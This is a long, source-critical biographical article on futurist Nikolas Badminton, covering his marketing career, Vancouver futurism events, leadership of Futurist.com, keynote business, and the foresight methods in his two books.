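# Nikolas Badminton: The Career of a Futurist and Keynote Speaker

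## From data analytics and advertising to futurism in Vancouver

Nikolas Badminton is a British-Canadian futurist, author and keynote speaker who leads the consultancy and website Futurist.com. Futurists study possible futures for a living, usually to advise organisations or speak to them. Badminton took up this work in Vancouver in his early forties, after a first career in customer data, consulting and advertising. He now lives in Toronto, according to Page Two, the publisher of his book *The Hope Engineer's Playbook* (September 2026). Premiere Speakers' *Nikolas Badminton* and AAE Speakers Bureau's *Nikolas Badminton*, both pages from agencies that sell his talks, still list him as travelling from Vancouver. Speakers Canada's *Nikolas Badminton* already places him in Toronto. That page has a 2022 copyright line, but most of its text must date from 2018, because it announces a documentary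 for that autumn. He had therefore left Vancouver by about 2022, and perhaps four years earlier.

### What a futurist does

In an essay for his website, Badminton (2022) describes a futurist as a person of "unbounded curiosity" who practises foresight, writes, organises events and challenges other people's lack of imagination. Foresight, or strategic foresight, means imagining several possible futures to improve decisions made now. He thinks companies already plan fairly well three to five years ahead, and he calls that planning "what is". Futurists look 10, 20, 30 or even 100 years ahead and ask "what if". He wants them to imagine bad futures as well as good ones.

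The futurist works in three steps, starting with signals. A signal is a single present-day event, invention or statistic that may indicate a coming change. The futurist judges its strength by the research and money going into it, the practical problems it solves, its forecast growth and its press coverage, though Badminton distrusts press coverage. The second step is to identify trends, which are sets of related signals that show change over time. The futurist then uses signals and trends to write scenarios, each describing one possible future, and tests plans against them. Badminton examines a scenario under eight headings: financial, organisational, regulatory, cultural, environmental, political, technological and social.

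His own example is electric vehicles. The futurist collects signals about the electrification of private cars and industrial machines, and groups them into a trend in which electric vehicles replace combustion engines, first for personal use and then in industry. The futurist then estimates when this will happen. A tractor may have to haul for ten hours or more a day, which the batteries of 2022 could not support, so Badminton thought it unlikely that electric heavy machinery would be common within five to ten years. Batteries would have to hold more energy for their size, farms would need chargers, and the investment would have to make sense. For the scenario, the team imagines a business in 2035 that has electrified its heavy machinery, makes its own solar power and stores it in portable charging stations. The team then works out how this would affect the company and its industry.

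This is a sensible enough way to get managers to think past the next budget, and it is not unique to Badminton, but it has some inconsistencies. He holds that signals are most useful while they are weak, yet early inventions tend to lack investment and forecast growth. He also warns executives to be careful about predictions because they narrow the possibilities too soon, but "electric vehicles will replace combustion engines" is a prediction by any ordinary standard. His partial remedy is to repeat the exercise at least once a year.

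### Customer data, then advertising

Badminton's education fits his later career. Tribal DDB Canada (2011), in announcing that it had hired him, gave his degree as Applied Psychology and Computing from Bournemouth University in England. There he studied the early internet, communication through computers, and artificial intelligence for processing human language. *Nikolas Badminton*, his profile in the company staff directory The Org, lists the same degree as a BSc and adds a BTEC, a British vocational qualification, in computing from Yeovil College. The two sources agree on the degree, but neither is a university record, and both probably got the details from him.

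The fullest chronology of Badminton's jobs comes from Champions Speakers, an agency that offers him for bookings. It gives one year and one title for each post, starting with "Head of Strategist Practice" at Lucent, the American maker of telephone equipment, in 1997. Badminton was 24 for most of that year, which is young for such a senior role at a firm of that size, so the agency may have paired the year he joined with the title he held when he left. In 2000 he became a technical and business architect at Epiphany, which sold software for customer relationship management. Such software records a company's dealings with each customer so that its marketers can decide whom to approach and with what offer. An architect works out how to fit it to the client's computers and sales routines.

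He then moved into consulting in the same field. He headed the marketing practice at Detica, a British consultancy known for data analysis, from 2002, and marketing intelligence at the consulting group Capgemini from 2003. Such work involves searching a client's customer records for patterns that help it decide where to spend its marketing money. In 2007 he joined MRM Worldwide, an agency for direct marketing, which sends advertising to chosen individuals and counts the replies. Speakers Canada credits him with helping Dell to change its direct marketing in 14 European countries through data and analytics. That would fit these years, but Speakers Canada gives neither a date nor an employer. The account of all five posts, from Lucent to MRM, relies on Champions Speakers' claims.

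The evidence improves from 2008. Champions Speakers lists him as strategy director at Blast Radius, a digital agency, in that year. Tribal DDB Canada confirmed the title and named his clients there as Microsoft, AT&T, the games company Electronic Arts and Kiwi Collection. It also mentioned a year of independent work building online communities for the United Nations and nonprofit organisations, which the speakers' agency leaves out.

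In March 2011, Tribal DDB, the digital arm of the advertising agency DDB Canada, made Badminton director of digital strategy in its Vancouver office. He led the team that planned online and social media campaigns for the Canadian Tourism Commission, the power utility BC Hydro and the University of British Columbia. A digital strategist decides whom a campaign should reach, through which channels, and how to measure its success. Badminton said then that he came "from the world of data and insights". He was already speaking publicly about the future, though on a narrow subject. That month he was due to talk about the future of mobile tagging at a mobile marketing event at the SXSW Interactive festival in Austin.

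Champions Speakers also says that Badminton lectured at the University of British Columbia in 2011 on social media metrics, the measurement of what online campaigns achieve, and was national digital strategist at the advertising agency TAXI in 2012. Unlike the DDB job, neither role is backed by an employer's announcement or similar evidence.

Badminton's last job before he became a full-time futurist was regional director for North America at Freelancer.com, an online marketplace where people and firms post jobs, from logo design to astrophysics, and freelancers around the world bid for them. The company listed him in that role among its contacts in a November 2014 press release, *Freelancer.com appoints Pete Cooper as Regional Director, Australasia and acquires SydStart* (2014). It described Cooper's equivalent job as media, communications and business development, so Badminton's was presumably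 similar. The company reported 13.6 million registered users at the time.

This job gave Badminton a subject to write about. In *The Future of Work and How Millennials are Changing the World*, first published in the Huffington Post, Badminton (2015) described how online freelancing was changing people's working lives, using as his example the company that paid him to promote it. The future of work and the sharing economy later became staples of his talks.

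### Cyborg Camp and the move into futurism

Accounts differ on when Badminton became a futurist. Champions Speakers says he has been at the forefront of foresight "for the past three decades" and lists him as "Futurist, Teacher, Researcher & Designer" at his own venture, Design:Culture:Mind, in 2006. But most of the jobs it lists for him up to 2012 are in marketing, and Tribal DDB did not call him a futurist in 2011. Speakers Canada says people began calling him one in 2014. That date is much more believable because it follows a series of events he organised in Vancouver while still employed in marketing and technology.

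The run began in late 2012, when Badminton and Kharis O'Connell drove to Portland, Oregon, to attend Cyborg Camp and meet Amber Case, who researches cyborg anthropology, the study of how people and their technology change one another. Badminton asked whether they could bring the event to Vancouver. Cyborg Camp was an unconference, a meeting whose attendees largely set the agenda, and it usually drew fewer than 100 people, according to the website Cyborg Anthropology. Cyborg Camp's archive includes both the 2012 Portland meeting and the 2013 Vancouver one.

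Cyborg Camp YVR (YVR is Vancouver's airport code) took place in May 2013, probably on Saturday the 11th. That date comes from *Vancouver is full of awesome cyborgs*, a preview by the event's media partner, Vancouver Is Awesome. Badminton has since given the date as the 13th, but he was recalling it ten years later. The preview introduced the theme through the smartphone, "the everyman's cybernetic implant", which people carry because it makes them feel like more than they are without it.

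Badminton chose the speakers and hosted, but gave no keynote. Case traced the history of the interface from physical buttons and levers, to screens whose buttons can change, to controls with no fixed place. She judged an interface by how quickly it lets a person take in what matters; a bad one can cause a car crash. Ryan Betts argued that policy, zoning and regulation, not technology, repair cities, and that they work slowly. O'Connell asked what companies owe to people whose needs they have manufactured. Ben Bashford imagined homes full of objects that communicate and cooperate. Other talks covered robotic surgery and its ethics, and displays that project directly into the eye.

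Speakers Canada says the day brought together "150 of the world's greatest thinkers". An attendance of 150 is plausible, though high for a Cyborg Camp. Badminton now sees the event as the one that set the course of his career, and his later career supports that view.

In June 2014 he and his Design:Culture:Mind team worked with the studio WOKE to run From Now, a day of six talks at a design studio in East Vancouver. Vancouver Is Awesome's *From Now recap the future lives in Vancouver* (2014) put the audience at about 250, while BetaKit's *At Vancouver’s From Now Conference, CBC’s Nora Young Urges Crowd to Evolve* reported "over 100". Nora Young, who hosted the CBC radio programme *Spark*, gave the morning keynote on connected cities. She argued that sensors and software should deliver services efficiently, but also leave room for surprise and give residents a stronger sense of where they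 live. She pointed to a project in Bristol that invited people to converse with lamp posts. Jonathan Tallant, of the University of Nottingham, spoke about the nature of time, and Michael Fergusson, founder of the company Ayogo, spoke about using play to improve health.

This time Badminton also spoke, on sex and technology. According to Vancouver Is Awesome, he expected more people to have sex in virtual and augmented worlds, with one another, with robots and with software that imitates a person. The columnist still introduced him as a "digital strategist".

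### Dark Futures and the Vancouver Futurists

O'Connell's talk complaining about manufactured needs was one of several at Cyborg Camp. Dark Futures, which Champions Speakers dates to 2014, devoted whole evenings to such complaints. For the 2016 edition, the organisers wrote on Meetup, a website for local groups, that society goes about its routine "oblivious to the psychological, physiological, macroeconomic and technological forces at work". They said that many conferences celebrate what innovation makes possible, but this one would discuss "hidden systems" that affect daily life whether or not people are aware of them. They asked whether anyone could wake up to these systems and change them, or even had a choice.

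The word "hidden" fits the programme only loosely, because debt, online courses and the news are all in plain view. The speakers argued that their effects go unnoticed. Stella Lee made the most concrete case that technology does harm. By her figures, online education was a $107 billion industry by the end of 2015. She argued that its standardised courses isolate and bore students, so that about 90 per cent drop out at some for-profit colleges. Her blurb gives no source for these numbers, and students also leave for-profit colleges for other reasons, including cost. Bartosz Bos described a "soft dystopia" in which force is unnecessary because small conveniences distract people from more pressing matters.

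Davyde Wachell discussed securitisation, which turns debts or future income into something investors can buy. He suggested that blockchain and crowdfunding would open it to small investors, and that encrypted lending might let criminals finance their operations privately. Jordan Eshpeter looked at how half-conscious beliefs about the end of the world affect people long before any catastrophe. A person who feels sure of extinction may consume without restraint, turn to survivalism, or work on settling space.

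Badminton spoke about journalism. He argued that billions of people with mobile connections can now report events and become the news at the same moment, so the mainstream press is no longer the record and supplies only part of the story. He concluded that "no one knows what the truth is any more". That is too strong, but the worry is recognisable, and it concerns the present, as did much of the evening. Little of the programme was foresight by the definitions he published six years later. He had also not yet turned bad futures into the planning method of his first book.

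An undated Meetup notice, apparently for a later edition, has a bleaker tone. It repeats the statement about hidden systems and adds that "today is darker than ever", with the hashtag "#collapse".

Between these events, Badminton led monthly conversations for the Vancouver Futurists, a group that also offered Dark Futures and Future Camp. He founded Future Camp in 2016, according to Champions Speakers. The group had 1,411 members on Meetup, a figure that measures sign-ups rather than attendance. Artificial intelligence was one of its seventeen listed subjects, which also included urban planning, the sharing economy, biohacking, the dark web and research on psychedelics.

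## Futurist.com, keynote clients and media appearances

The evenings in Vancouver gave Badminton a local audience. In 2018 he began working with Futurist.com, a Seattle business, and about three years later he was running it.

### Glen Hiemstra and the handover

Glen Hiemstra, who founded Futurist.com, taught at three universities in Washington State before becoming a professional futurist some 40 years ago, according to the podcast page for 12 Geniuses' *Futurist Friday with Glen Hiemstra* (2022). By the company's own account, he was working on a project called Smart Seattle in 1993 when a colleague, Jan Greylorn, told him about Mosaic, soon to become the first widely popular web browser, and about the registry where people could claim domain names. Hiemstra had studied communication over the internet since 1980 and immediately saw why this mattered. He was surprised to find that neither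 the World Future Society nor Alvin Toffler, the author of *Future Shock*, had taken Futurist.com, and he registered it.

By 1995 Hiemstra had a website, set up with help from Brenda Cooper, then an IT manager for a small city and later a science fiction writer. The site offered free articles and advertised his talks and consulting. He tried several times to turn his practice into a team, most recently in 2013, when he set up the Futurist.com Think Tank, a group of associated experts.

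Hiemstra's starting point is the opposite of the one Badminton brought with him. Danaylov (2020) explains in *Futurist.COM Founder Glen Hiemstra on 40 Years of Futurism* that Hiemstra concentrates more on the "preferred future", the one a client wants, than on the probable or possible ones. Badminton came from Dark Futures and in 2021 published a book chapter called "Start with Dystopia". The company history calls the two practices "hugely complementary", which is fair, since a planner needs to know both what to aim for and what to avoid.

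The handover almost certainly took place in 2021. Danaylov still called Hiemstra founder and CEO on 18 November 2020. Champions Speakers lists Badminton as Chief Futurist from 2021, and ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security specialists, used that title when it interviewed him before its November 2021 conference. The company history, written for the handover, dates it to "over 27 years" after 1993, which is consistent with 2021. Hiemstra became Founder and Futurist Emeritus and remained involved "at a distance".

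The ownership of the business is less clear. In the company history, Badminton takes the reins "for the next 27 years, and beyond", with no mention of a sale. Executive Speakers' *Glen Hiemstra*, an agency page still online in June 2026, calls Hiemstra "founder and owner". Agencies often leave old biographies in place, so this is weak evidence that Hiemstra kept the business. No known source documents a change of ownership.

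It is also unclear how much of a team remains. An older biography from the booking agency GSpeakers says Badminton runs the think tank with Hiemstra and names nine other experts, including the writer Ramez Naam and the futurist Bronwyn Williams. But the company's current sales material is almost entirely about Badminton.

### Keynotes, workshops and fees

Badminton's main product is the keynote, which he gives in person, by video from his own studio, or to a mixed in-person and remote audience. He discusses the client's aims beforehand and researches the industry. Champions Speakers lists thirteen subjects for him, from waste and agriculture to insurance and the metaverse. Nobody is an expert in all of them, so clients are presumably paying for a way of thinking about change rather than deep knowledge of their trade.

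In one exercise from the talks, "5 Minutes to Future", each person picks a signal that could change the world and writes down three good and three bad things about it. They then ask what would happen if it affected people and communities, their industry, and their own daily tasks. Anyone who wants to go further names one thing to start doing and one to stop. Badminton also sells a game, played throughout a keynote, in which the audience combines signals, trends and scenarios into stories about their organisation.

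Workshops teach these skills at greater length. They also cover backcasting, which means starting from an imagined future and working backwards to the steps that would lead there. Another method they teach is causal layered analysis, a way of examining the systems, worldviews and myths beneath a problem's headlines. As a coach, Badminton helps executives add foresight to their planning and can supply monthly or quarterly reports on signals and trends. He also coaches companies' in-house futurists and people who want to give futurist keynotes. In consulting projects, he and the think tank do the research and write the scenarios with the client.

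The company promotes foresight partly on financial grounds. It advertises that organisations with strong foresight have 33 per cent higher profitability and 200 per cent higher growth than average, but doesn't name the research beside the figures. Badminton made a looser version of the claim to ISACA, citing unnamed studies and Elon Musk's early vision for Tesla and SpaceX. Even if the figures are right, they may not show that foresight causes profit, since profitable companies can more easily afford foresight departments. The Musk example is also weak evidence because people choose it knowing that his companies succeeded.

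Two agencies publish prices for Badminton's talks. In June 2026 the British agency Raise the Bar quoted £18,000 to £20,000 for a talk in the UK and £6,000 to £7,000 for a virtual one, which is about two-thirds less. The American agency SpeakInc gave a range of $20,000 to $30,000 in December 2025, and Executive Speakers lists Hiemstra at the same range. These are asking prices, and clients may pay different amounts. Neither Raise the Bar nor SpeakInc gives a price for coaching or consulting.

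### How many clients?

The most prominent number in Badminton's marketing is how many organisations he has worked with. It was already over 300 when he took over Futurist.com, and still was in February 2023, when Danaylov, writing as Socrates (2023), introduced him to podcast listeners as a friend in *Nikolas Badminton on Facing Our Futures*. It rose to over 400 by April 2024, over 500 in December 2025 and over 600 by June 2026, and was still over 600 that November.

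The stated total stayed flat for about two years and then doubled in less than three and a half, but the real growth may have been steadier, since "over 300" could mean anything from 301 to 399. Badminton also does not update the total everywhere. On a web page that Badminton (2026) posted in March, the main biography gives the total as over 500 organisations, while the author's note underneath gives it as over 300.

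The bigger problem is that he counts a company that booked him for an hour the same as one that hired him for a long foresight project. In December 2025 he described the total as organisations he had "spoken to, and worked with". The total also covers "30+ years", starting well before he was a futurist, so some names may come from his marketing career. Microsoft and AT&T, for instance, were his clients at the digital agency Blast Radius, and both later appeared on his list of companies advised as a futurist. He may have worked for them again, but the list does not separate his agency work from his work as a futurist.

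The figure of 600 is believable as a count of audiences and clients over a whole career, at about 20 a year, but it would not be as a count of consulting projects.

Badminton's biographies repeatedly list NASA, Google, the UK Home Office and the US Department of State but never explain what he did for them. Raise the Bar prints praise from Disney, Intel, TD Bank and Verizon without naming the people who gave it, and most of it is clearly about talks. Futurist.com's *Explore Water, Energy, and Food Resiliency with Nikolas Badminton* attributes the Disney praise to Jayson Aquilante, a director at the company. This is reasonable evidence that Disney heard Badminton speak, but it does not show that he advised the company on strategy.

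His biographies also say that he is a fellow of the Royal Society for Arts, Manufactures and Commerce (RSA) and a member of Chatham House, the London institute for international affairs. Champions Speakers dates these affiliations to 2021 and 2022. Both bodies accept paying members from outside academia. The affiliations suggest an interest in public affairs, but neither is an award for work in foresight.

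### Engagements that hosts confirm

One of the clearest confirmations of Badminton's keynote work comes from ISACA, which booked him for EVOLVE, its online conference on emerging technology, on 16 and 17 November 2021. He planned to touch on artificial general intelligence, quantum computing, blockchain and the metaverse. In an interview beforehand, though, he told ISACA's readers to start with the basics of upgrading old systems, cybersecurity and solid product development, which was sound advice for that audience. He also complained that public relations people and marketers had rather taken over business, though he was a former digital strategist himself. He thought an organisation's sense of community tends to break down at about 120 people, after which communication suffers.

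American Express hosted Badminton and is on his client list, so its account gives a rare view of what a client received. Its *Digital Transcendence Amid the Fourth Industrial Revolution* describes a webinar that the company produced in May, evidently in 2021, with Financial Executives International Canada, whose executive director, Georgina Blanas, appeared alongside Badminton. According to American Express' *Digital Transcendence and Bionic Businesses*, he urged companies to become "bionic" by using behavioural data, building an understanding of how people think into the business, and sharing knowledge through internal and external networks. He said that when he asks clients where they will be in 25 years, half reply that they may not exist.

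Some of his answers there have aged better than others. He called cryptocurrency an asset class and not a currency, a view that he admitted was unpopular among futurists and that holds up well. He expected the larger disruption to come from money issued by Google, Facebook or Amazon, and cited Gresham's law as the case where a private currency becomes as valuable as an official one. He misstated the law, which holds that when people must accept two kinds of money at the same value, they spend the worse and hoard the better. He also praised Disney for seeing that theme parks would no longer be the core of its business, and said the company would have failed if it had counted on customers going back. Customers did go back, and the parks have since earned Disney far more profit than streaming.

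Other hosts confirm less. The National Retail Federation listed him as a speaker at NRF Protect, its retail security event, probably in 2024, but the listing does not show his session. York University's Schulich business school has his profile on its executive education site. This supports Champions Speakers' description of him as a visiting lecturer there from 2023, though the profile does not name a course. Both hosts used biographies that Badminton or his agents evidently supplied, so they confirm that he was booked but not that the biographies are accurate. Elevate, a Toronto technology festival, printed that he had been "studying futures for over 40 years", which would mean he started at about age ten, since he turned 50 around that time.

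The best evidence of Badminton's work beyond speaking concerns the United Nations. In April 2019 the UN's climate change secretariat, the UNFCCC, launched Resilience Frontiers in South Korea. UNFCCC's *Resilience Lab at COP 25 Looks Beyond 2030* describes it as five days of foresight in which 100 people considered how to make the world more resilient to climate change over the long term. Champions Speakers lists Badminton as a futurist for the initiative in 2019. It also quotes Youssef Nassef, the UNFCCC's adaptation director, as saying it was "a pleasure engaging Nik in foresight work relating to climate change". Nassef's direct knowledge makes the quote good evidence, but it appears in Badminton's marketing rather than a UN publication, and Nassef does not say what Badminton produced.

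In a testimonial published by the agency National Speakers Bureau, a senior director at the University of Waterloo writes that Badminton hosted an event so well that the university engaged him as strategic curator of its Innovation Summit. Champions Speakers dates the summit to 2017. The position resembles his role at Cyborg Camp.

### Podcasts, press and documentaries

Since 2016 Badminton has hosted a podcast, *Exponential Minds*, on which he interviews futurists, designers and writers about the effects of fast-moving technology. His guests have included Hiemstra, several members of the think tank, the science fiction novelists Madeline Ashby and Karl Schroeder, and Kharis O'Connell, with whom he brought Cyborg Camp to Vancouver. In March 2026 Badminton released *Unintended Consequences*, an animation made with the voice actor and animator Mark Van EE, in which he enters a cryochamber in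 the late 2030s and wakes in 2150.

According to the agency Champions Speakers, Badminton wrote for the Huffington Post from 2012, Forbes and *Momentum Magazine* from 2015, and TechCrunch from 2016. His Huffington Post article on freelancing supports the first claim, but the others rely on the agency's list. The same list is the source for his appearances as a guest futurist on the Vancouver stations Roundhouse Radio and CKNW in 2015, CTV News in 2016, Global News in 2017 and SiriusXM in 2019. These appearances are plausible, because broadcasters like to have a regular guest on technology, but the agency gives no programme or subject for any of them.

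The claims about the BBC, VICE and The Atlantic have even less support. An older biography, on a National Angel Capital Organization profile page, says he appears "regularly" on all three. More recent biographies say the three outlets have featured his "essential research", which could mean only that an article quoted him once. None gives a headline or a date, so his biographies are the only evidence for these credits until someone produces an original item.

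His interviews elsewhere are easy to confirm. In October 2023 he discussed the backstory of Futurist.com and the world beyond 2100 on a podcast hosted by Brett King and Katie King (The Futurist, *Facing Our Futures*, 2023). Gulf News' *Will AI be smarter than humans?* reports a video interview with him about the dangers of AI. In April 2024 he discussed the future of futurism on *My Wildest Prediction*, a Euronews Business podcast. *Is a simulation wrapping around us?* (Rodriguez Martinez and Goodwin, 2024), which introduces that episode, credits him with more than three decades of giving talks and mentoring executives and officials, a claim that Euronews seems to have taken unchecked from his publicity.

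His best-documented screen role is in *Smart Drugs*, a film by the Toronto director Ann Shin that the Documentary Channel broadcast in May 2019. According to a Canadian Press report on CFJC Today, *‘Smart Drugs’ features experiment among those fuelled by need to succeed* (2019), Shin recruited Badminton to take nootropics, which people use in the hope of thinking better, for five months while he worked a hectic schedule and a doctor monitored him. He went to Silicon Valley, where such drugs have a following. Afterwards he called them "a safe way of really giving yourself an edge" on particular tasks, though not for 40 hours a week, and wanted medical researchers to study them more seriously.

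One man who knows what he is taking cannot show that a drug works, let alone that it is safe over the long term. Stan Floresco, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, told the Canadian Press that advertising claims for such supplements are typically bogus, and that attention-deficit drugs may keep people awake but make them less creative. According to the report, Badminton was living in Vancouver when Shin recruited him and had "recently moved to Toronto" by May 2019, so he probably moved in 2018 or early 2019.

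Badminton's biographies also call him a "key advisor" to *The Age of A.I.*, a documentary series with the actor Robert Downey Jr. The page for the series on its producer Network Entertainment's website lists eight episodes, a 2019 launch on YouTube and 45 million views, but no advisers. Network Entertainment is a Vancouver company, and Badminton was then well known in the city as a futurist, so it could easily have consulted him, but no credit or statement from the production confirms that it did or indicates what he advised on. The claim that he appeared in *2050*, a series by the Franklin Institute, a science museum in Philadelphia, also comes from his biographies.

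## His two books and their planning methods

Badminton sets out his methods in two books. *Facing Our Futures* (Bloomsbury Business, 2023) teaches managers to imagine bad futures as well as good ones. *The Hope Engineer's Playbook* (Page Two, 23 September 2026) is about getting an organisation to build the good ones.

The earlier book grew out of "Start with Dystopia", his opening chapter for the collection *The Future Starts Now*. By his own account, Bloomsbury signed him in March 2021. That autumn he wrote 86,000 words in 50 days in California, then spent the following year cutting them. His 2023 statement that he had acquired Futurist.com from Hiemstra in 2021 is the clearest evidence that the business changed hands.

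### The case for imagining the worst

Badminton argues that leaders plan from a comfortable picture of the future and therefore miss the risks. Elections are held every few years, and boards pay executives for short-term growth, so few people in charge have a reason to look further ahead. In *Foresight*, a favourable 2025 article, Bremer quotes him as accepting that dystopian futures are "highly likely". If a team imagines one in detail, it can look for the decisions that would lead there and make different ones. Jim Kennedy, a consultant who reviewed the book for theHRDIRECTOR magazine, explains that a company that faces its worst fears learns what it does not want and can work to prevent it.

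Bremer adds that many people privately dread the future, but that at work anything other than optimism is taboo. This is probably the best argument for the method. An employee who predicts the company's decline may look disloyal unless the facilitator has asked everyone in the room to do it. Badminton likes to ask a board, "What if the world no longer needs you?" and then sit in silence.

His psychology is less sound, as he blames negativity bias and confirmation bias for keeping people in their "accepted happy reality". Confirmation bias, the habit of noticing evidence for what one already believes, fits well enough. But negativity bias means giving bad news more weight than good, which should make people dwell on dystopias, so he seems to mean optimism bias.

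It is also unclear how probable these dystopias should be. The events company FITC, announcing his talk on the subject, described true dystopias as "fantastical, unbelievable" and the worst situations people can imagine, which is hard to reconcile with "highly likely". The difference matters because an unbelievable future may help a team think more freely, but a company should spend money on preventing a likely one. None of the public outlines of his method includes a step for estimating probabilities, so a team would have to do that separately.

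### How the Positive Dystopia Canvas works

The book's planning method is the Positive Dystopia Canvas, also called the Positive-Dystopia Framework. It began in about 2020 as a purely positive exercise for a client that wanted a four- or five-hour introduction to futures work. Badminton added the dystopian half while writing the book, drawing on his Dark Futures evenings.

The published method has ten steps, but no public outline lists them all. Bremer gives seven phases, in this order:

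1. The team chooses a focal issue. Badminton's example in the book is Organization X, a fictional company that wants to make farming resilient and sustainable in a world of megacities.
2. It writes foundational principles, both positive and dystopian.
3. It scans themes related to the issue.
4. It looks for signals of change within them.
5. It identifies the trends that the signals suggest.
6. It develops scenarios for the 2030s, 2040s and 2050s.
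7. It works these up into speculative futures and compares them with the organisation's present and future strategy.

Most of this is the ordinary sequence of signals, trends and scenarios that Badminton teaches elsewhere, but the paired principles are distinctive. In one pair, the positive principle is to judge solutions by human needs instead of by what the technology can do, and the dystopian principle is to put the technology first and treat human needs as "secondary and inconvenient". The team then applies both versions to the same signals and trends.

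In a hypothetical case, Organization X's signal is a cheap sensor that controls irrigation. Under the positive principle, the team might imagine farmers who own their sensors and share the data to save water. Under the dystopian principle, it might imagine a supplier that cuts off the water when a farmer misses a payment. The team could take a product idea from the first scenario and use the second to identify a term that the company should keep out of its contracts.

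Badminton offers a "what if" sentence for writing the scenarios, with blanks for the date, the solutions in use, the opportunities and risks they create, and the parts of life they affect. He likes to turn the finished scenarios into fiction, film or art so clients can feel what a future would be like. In his summary of the book for the Next Big Idea Club, an app for audio summaries of non-fiction, he tells writers to choose unusual heroes over "rugged billionaires" and to include dull things such as waste management and accountants. He also tells them to consider the opposite of each outcome and then make it worse.

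Another futurist, Heather Vescent, asked Badminton who decides what counts as positive, and he answered that he does. He admits that a company could swap the two columns and treat equality as the threat to its business. He expects that anyone who tried this, unless they were a psychopath, would realise they were probably doing something wrong, which seems optimistic. A harder problem is that his dystopian principles stand for greed, inequality and collapse, which few boards would openly choose. Many real decisions involve two respectable aims, such as cheap food and decent farm wages, and a list of good and bad principles is little help with those.

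### Backcasting and a five-minute exercise

Backcasting is one way to connect a scenario set in the 2040s to what someone should do next week. A backcaster starts with a chosen future and works out what must already have happened for it to exist, while a forecaster projects present trends forward. Badminton discussed the method alongside the Canvas when Socrates interviewed him about the book in February 2023.

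For example, a city that wants to reuse all its waste water in 2045 might need the last treatment plant to open by 2043. Construction would then have to start by about 2038, and the city would have to secure land and permits before that, so it may need to reserve the land now. A planner can also work backward from a dystopia, tracing the decisions that led to it to find the last point at which someone could have stopped it. Backcasting produces a list of assumptions that people can check, but it cannot prove that the chain of events is realistic.

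Badminton's keynotes include a much quicker exercise, "5 Minutes to Future". *Shift from hype to hope*, on his website, gives the steps but no worked example, so this one is invented. The manager of a restaurant chain picks the arrival of effective weight-loss pills as her signal.

She writes down three benefits: fewer people develop diabetes, patients who hate needles can get treatment, and pills are easier to ship than injections. She also lists three harms: some patients feel sick, others cannot afford the drug, and many regain weight when they stop. Next she asks "what if" at three levels. In the wider world, millions of people eat less. In her industry, restaurants sell fewer large meals and desserts. In her own work, she has to rethink portion sizes and food orders. She decides to start offering half portions at two branches and to stop signing long contracts for dessert ingredients.

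The exercise is useful because it moves very quickly from a piece of news to a small, reversible decision. But requiring three benefits and three harms makes every signal look evenly balanced, and the exercise doesn't include estimating how likely the change is. The manager should test her answer at two branches before she changes the whole chain.

### Reviews and honours

Reviewers disagreed about *Facing Our Futures*. Publishers Weekly, the American trade magazine, reviewed it in November 2022, before publication, and found the explanation of the ten steps "convoluted". Its reviewer could not tell how the "what if" statements in step seven differed from the hypotheses in step one, and judged the framework "too complicated to be useful". Kennedy found the tools simple and the process clever, and said the book had fired up his imagination, though he doubted that it would turn a reader into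 a skilled workshop facilitator.

Both could be right, since a method may be easy to follow when its inventor runs the session and hard to learn from a book. Badminton partly concedes this, saying that the framework was complicated to write but easy to draw on a whiteboard. Although the framework is the book's main contribution, he has also said that readers can skip the two or three chapters about it and still get a good grounding in foresight.

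*Back to the Future* (2023), a review in the Association for Talent Development's *TD Magazine*, called the book repetitive and "too ideological", and objected that people who try to predict the future have repeatedly failed. The reviewer was new to the subject and remained sceptical, but thought the framework could help leaders prepare for change. The objection about prediction does not fully apply, because Badminton tells readers to explore several futures instead of predicting one. The charge of ideology is stronger, given how he chooses his principles.

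Badminton's publicity emphasises the book's honours. J.P. Morgan's *Summer Reading List 2023* includes the book, which the private bank named its "Next Gen Pick". According to Funds Society, the bank's client advisers submitted hundreds of non-fiction titles, which the bank narrowed down by timeliness, quality and appeal to its clients. A sub-committee chose the Next Gen Pick. The selection shows that people at the bank thought wealthy clients would enjoy the book, but they were not judging whether the Canvas improves planning. J.P. Morgan is also on Badminton's client list, but it is not clear whether it hired him before or after choosing the book.

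The other honour is weaker. Badminton and his agents call the book a "Top-50 Business Book", and Next Big Idea Club's *The Top 50 Business Books of 2023* ranks it 49th. The club based the list on the popularity of 15-minute audio summaries in its app, not on the choices of its well-known curators, who include Malcolm Gladwell and Susan Cain. The ranking therefore shows that a fair number of users played Badminton's summary. His claim to a "number one best-seller" refers only to Amazon's category for business research and development.

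The bookseller The Nile reprints several endorsements, including one from Paul Polman, the former chief executive of Unilever. Some of the others come from people who already knew Badminton's work, because Youssef Nassef had engaged him at the UN and Bronwyn Williams had co-edited the collection that includes his chapter. Loes Damhof, who holds a UNESCO chair in futures literacy, has relevant expertise and no obvious tie to him, so her praise for the book's "practical tools" probably matters most.

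### Has anyone tested the method?

There is no known independent test of the Canvas. The agency Speakers Associates advertises that Badminton's methods "have been tested in serious rooms first", which can only mean that he has used them with clients. He says he experimented on clients while writing the book, and that he told them he was doing so. In 2023 he said that a large engineering company had hired him for a seventh time and that the people he trained there had taken the work around the world. Repeat business is decent evidence that a client found the sessions worthwhile, but not that its plans improved.

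Badminton and Bremer both cite a 2018 study by René Rohrbeck and Menes Etingue Kum. Futurist.com advertises the study's profit and growth figures without naming it. Badminton misquoted the study in a 2023 interview, reporting higher profitability as higher revenue and higher growth as higher market capitalisation. The study followed companies over time, which makes it better evidence than data from a single point in time, but it came out before Badminton devised the Canvas, so it cannot show that his version works.

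A fair test would give some teams the Canvas and similar teams an ordinary scenario workshop of the same length. Judges who did not know which method each team had used could then compare the risks the teams found, and check a few years later whether the companies had acted on them. Blanke and Cascelli (2026) interviewed Badminton for a student project at OCAD University in Toronto, but they tried out their own model, not his.

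### Hope as a planning method

*The Hope Engineer's Playbook* has seven chapters, with features between them on large hope projects around the world. Its method is the Hopeful Futures Framework, which the publisher, Page Two, describes as a cycle of three stages called Explore, Empower and Execute. Page Two does not define the stages, but Badminton's recent essays and talks suggest that leaders explore signals, trends and scenarios, empower their teams by setting ambitious goals and finding ways to reach them, and then carry out the work. The book also offers "hope resolutions", workshop exercises, ways to structure stories about the future, and advice on using generative AI to sharpen questions.

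The theory comes from the American psychologist Charles R. Snyder, whose paper *Hope Theory: Rainbows in the Mind* Badminton calls foundational. In Snyder's theory, hope requires a goal, the ability to think of routes to it (pathways), and the belief that one can start along those routes and keep going (agency). For example, someone who wants to change careers and can list five courses to take, but doubts that she would finish any of them, has pathways without much agency. If she were determined but knew of only one course, its closure would leave her stuck.

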